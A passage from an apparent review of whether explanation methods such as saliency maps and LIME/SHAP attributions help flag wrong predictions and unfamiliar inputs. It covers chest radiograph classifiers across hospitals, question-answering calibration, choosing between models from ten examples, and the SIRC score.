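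The mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal. Suppose a classifier reports 100 enlarged hearts and 100 hazy patches in the lungs, and every heart map has an enrichment of 1.9 and every patch map 1.3, which are close to the medians for the two findings in Vietnam. Enrichment then can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either finding. But if 80 of the heart answers and 20 of the patch answers are right, the AUROC over all 200 is 0.80. At a hospital where those two counts are swapped, it is 0.20.

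The study's results for individual findings fit this account. For DenseNet-121, the median AUROC of enrichment within a finding was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Vietnam, a much smaller gap than between the overall figures of 0.484 and 0.618. Other differences between the sites may also contribute to the overall gap. For example, software extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, so some of the "wrong" answers there may be real findings that the labels missed.

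This suggests that the baseline should also include the name of the finding, which is always available to the software. A detector that used the name could learn without any map that heart answers are more reliable than patch answers, but it would have to relearn this at each hospital.

Chapagai and colleagues also refitted both detectors with labels from each site. In Vietnam, enrichment now had the right sign, with a positive weight of 0.348, but it didn't clearly help. The gain for DenseNet-121's positive answers was only 0.009, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.024.

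For positive answers, enrichment was almost unrelated to the margin, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.15, so the usual reason for such a result, that enrichment repeats what the margin already shows, does not fit. The layout of the map was new information, as the four-cell example suggests it can be, but it was of little use for judging whether the answer was right. A confident false positive comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive.

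Enrichment is also a coarse measure. It treats the whole chest as one region, so a map that highlights the wrong lung scores as well as one that highlights the correct lung. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's positive answers had an enrichment below 1, the value for a map spread evenly over the image. The maps did vary at a finer scale. On a set of Stanford findings that radiologists had outlined, the strongest point of the DenseNet-121 map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points that other radiologists marked. An operator doesn't have such outlines but could, for example, compare a map for an enlarged heart with the heart alone rather than the whole chest. Chapagai and colleagues say that other summaries, such as disagreement between explanation methods, might behave differently.

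### Findings the classifier missed

The study's most favourable results for explanations were on negative answers, where an error means a missed finding. For DenseNet-121, enrichment had AUROCs of 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Vietnam. These are well below 0.5, so a concentrated map was a sign that the classifier may have missed a finding. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these errors as near misses, in which the network detects real evidence in the chest but not enough to pass the threshold.

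The margin also identifies near misses, because they lie just below the threshold. With the detectors fitted at the NIH, enrichment therefore added at most 0.002 for DenseNet-121 and 0.008 for the transformer. Refitting at the new sites gave larger gains:

| Model and site | Gain for missed findings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.030 | 0.020 to 0.041 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.052 | 0.028 to 0.078 |
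| DenseNet-121, Vietnam | 0.024 | 0.018 to 0.029 |

This is real added value, because the researchers also refitted the baseline and tested both detectors on patients left out of the fitting. But they added this analysis after the planned one, so it needs confirmation. The baseline also didn't include the name of the finding, so part of the gain may come from differences between findings.

The gains also require labelled radiographs from the new hospital, which may be better used to adjust the model's decision threshold. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 detected only 0.8% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs), down from 42.4% at the NIH. It still ranked patients with edema above those without it fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. Lowering the threshold would therefore catch many of the missed cases, so a hospital should probably do that first.

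Ademola and Bodhani (2026) used explanations for a related decision, when to hand a case to a person. They combined explanation quality with confidence, and Chapagai and colleagues describe the gains as marginal. The study used a single chest radiograph dataset, so it tested whether explanations help under familiar conditions, not at a new hospital.

### Text models in new domains

Explanations have done better with text. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages in the SQuAD dataset, then tried to predict which of its answers on three other datasets would be wrong. TriviaQA uses text from the web. HotpotQA has questions that often require several steps of reasoning. SQuAD-Adv adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage.

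Their explanation scores group words by type. LIME or SHAP first assigns an attribution $\phi_i$ to each word $i$. The software then adds up the attributions of all the words with some property $v$, such as being a proper noun in the question:

$$F_v = \sum_{i \text{ has } v} \phi_i$$

For a question about Marie Curie, attributions of 0.3 for "Marie" and 0.2 for "Curie" would add up to a proper-noun score of 0.5. If the score were near zero, the name would have had little influence on the model's answer, and the answer would deserve less trust. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, learns from 500 labelled examples which of these sums go with wrong answers, so nobody has to write a rule for this.

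One baseline uses the model's top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. A second adds the word types used in the full method, but not the attributions, so comparing it with the full method isolates what the explanations contribute.

Ye and Durrett's measure is the average quality of the accepted answers as the system accepts more and more of them, starting with the most trusted. The best possible value is below 100, because the model gets some questions wrong. The averages over 20 random splits were:

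| New data | Highest probability | Probabilities and lengths | With word types | With LIME attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

Attributions helped on all three datasets, but only the gain on SQuAD-Adv was large. The misleading sentences added to that dataset share many words with the question, so they can make the model confident in a wrong answer. Attributions plausibly help here because they show which words the model relied on, and confidence does not. The gains were 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.6 on HotpotQA, which have no added misleading sentences. SHAP did slightly worse than LIME on all three datasets.

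These detectors had labels from the new domain, like the refitted ones in the radiograph study. Ye and Durrett also tested detectors on domains they weren't fitted on. A detector fitted on HotpotQA scored 77.9 on TriviaQA, compared with 76.7 for the highest probability, and one fitted on TriviaQA scored 77.0 on HotpotQA, compared with 75.7. However, a detector fitted on SQuAD-Adv scored only 72.9 on TriviaQA and 71.4 on HotpotQA, well below the scores for the highest probability. As with the hospitals, fitting a detector to explanations from one domain could make it worse in another.

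In another experiment, they fitted the detector on a mixture of familiar questions and questions from one new domain, then tested it on familiar questions mixed with questions from a different new domain. This is closer to real use, where an operator can collect some unfamiliar inputs but can't anticipate all of them. Attributions improved on the word-type baseline in all six pairings, by 0.5 to 6.6 points. In the four pairings with gains above 2 points, the unseen domain was SQuAD-Adv or HotpotQA.

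The confidence baseline could have been stronger. Because the researchers treated the model as a black box, they left out the dropout-based uncertainty estimates used in earlier work. Retraining the model on the 500 labelled examples, which requires full access to it, gave better results than the detector on SQuAD-Adv (92.7 against 83.9) and HotpotQA (82.5 against 78.2), and slightly worse results on TriviaQA (77.6 against 78.7). LIME and SHAP need many extra passes through the model for each question, so explanations seem most useful to a team that can't retrain the model and doesn't pay for each query.

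*CATfOOD* (2023) criticises the method for using only black-box explanations and for reducing them to totals for word types. It extends the method to attention-based and gradient-based explanations, and adds information about the meaning of the words that the explanation marks as important.

In all these experiments, the detector's task is to identify wrong answers, so it could do well without being able to tell a TriviaQA question from a SQuAD question.

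### Choosing between models with ten examples

Attributions may also help a team decide which model to use. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023) compared models that did about equally well on familiar text but differently on new text. The task was to rank two models correctly using only ten labelled examples from the new domain.

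The obvious way to compare the models, counting how many of the ten examples each gets right, often produces a tie. If two models have true accuracies of 95% and 98% and make independent errors, both will get all ten right about half the time. On one synthetic dataset with such a pair, choosing by accuracy on ten examples found the better model 58% of the time, while choosing by an attribution score found it every time.

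The attribution scores measure how far a model relies on a known shortcut. One dataset, PAWS, contains pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". A model that only checks for shared words will wrongly treat these as paraphrases. One score averages the attributions of the swapped words. The other two tests in the table use HANS, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, which targets two similar shortcuts. The figures are the percentages of model pairs put in the right order:

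| Method | PAWS | HANS, shared word sequences | HANS, shared clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Accuracy on ten examples | 88.7 | 90.6 | 81.6 |
| Best attribution score | 91.4 | 91.3 | 87.1 |

On PAWS, the model with the higher average confidence was usually the worse one. Attributions did far better than confidence, but on two of the three tests they were only slightly better than counting right answers. For each test, the table shows the best score, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. The other five scores they tried on PAWS got between 56.6% and 76.2% of pairs right, so a team that picked the wrong one would have done better to count right answers.

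The models in the table mostly shared a design and differed in how much of the new data they had seen in training. When the researchers compared models of different designs, attribution scores often ranked the same model higher whichever ten examples they drew, but that model wasn't always the better one. On PAWS, one score identified the better model 99.6% of the time for two pairs of models and never for two other pairs. A difference in attributions can thus show that two models work differently without showing which is better.

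Singhal and colleagues sensibly suggest using attribution scores together with accuracy, but their tables compare the two as alternatives. Their results also describe a model's average behaviour, so a score that identifies the better model using ten examples may not help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

### Adding a second score for unfamiliar inputs

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) makes the same kind of comparison for unfamiliar inputs, using secondary scores taken from a network's features. These scores aren't explanations, but an attribution score could replace them.

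They want a system to accept right answers and reject everything else, whether the input is OOD or the classifier has simply made a mistake. Softmax already separates right answers from wrong ones well, so their method, SIRC, leaves it mostly unchanged and uses a secondary score $S_2$ only when that score is unusually low. If $S_1$ is the highest class probability, the combined score is

$$C = -(1 - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-(S_2 - a)/\sigma_2}\right), \qquad a = \mu_2 - 3\sigma_2$$

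where $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S_2$ on familiar data. Take an input with a top probability of 0.9. If its secondary score is average, the second bracket is 1.05 and $C$ is −0.105, close to the −0.1 that softmax alone would give. If its secondary score is five standard deviations below average, the bracket is 8.39 and $C$ falls to −0.839.

The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes, averaged over five training runs. Every column uses correctly classified familiar images as the comparison group. Feature size is measured as in GradNorm, and the residual measures how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions of the training features.

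| Score | Wrong answers | Nine OOD sets, average | Near-OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.856 |
| Feature size alone | 0.481 | 0.782 | 0.523 |
| Residual alone | 0.476 | 0.585 | 0.443 |
| Softmax and feature size | 0.903 | 0.915 | 0.856 |
| Softmax and residual | 0.904 | 0.926 | 0.855 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 | 0.820 |

On this network, the residual alone was much worse than feature size alone at detecting OOD images, but it improved detection more when added to softmax. Choosing between the two by their separate AUROCs would therefore have meant adding the wrong one. When the detector accepted 95% of correctly classified images, adding the residual lowered the average share of OOD images it accepted from 43.3% to 35.0%. The improvement came mainly from images such as textures and random noise. Neither the residual nor feature size improved detection on the near-OOD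 set.

SIRC limits the damage from a misleading secondary score. On MobileNetV2, a smaller network, the residual tended to make OOD images look more familiar than ordinary ones, with an average AUROC of 0.414. Xia and Bouganis report in their supplement that adding it to softmax still raised the average AUROC slightly, from 0.915 to 0.918. The second bracket stays close to 1 unless the secondary score is far below its usual range, so a misleading score rarely has much effect. The logistic regression in the radiograph study lacked this protection because it gave enrichment the same weight however ordinary the map was. SIRC also needs no labelled errors or OOD images, since its two settings come from familiar data.

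To test an attribution score this way, a team would use it as $S_2$ and check whether the combination beats softmax on kinds of OOD input that weren't used to design the score. The team should also try feature size and the residual, which take less computation than most attribution maps. If either gives the same gain, using the map as a detector isn't worth the extra computation.

The method can do little about very confident mistakes, because it multiplies the secondary score's effect by $1 - S_1$. Suppose the skin classifier gives a scar a 0.999 probability of being a carcinoma, and the scar's attribution score is five standard deviations below average. The combined score is −0.008. A familiar lesion with a top probability of 0.99 and an ordinary attribution map scores −0.010, so the method would still rank the scar's prediction as safer to accept.
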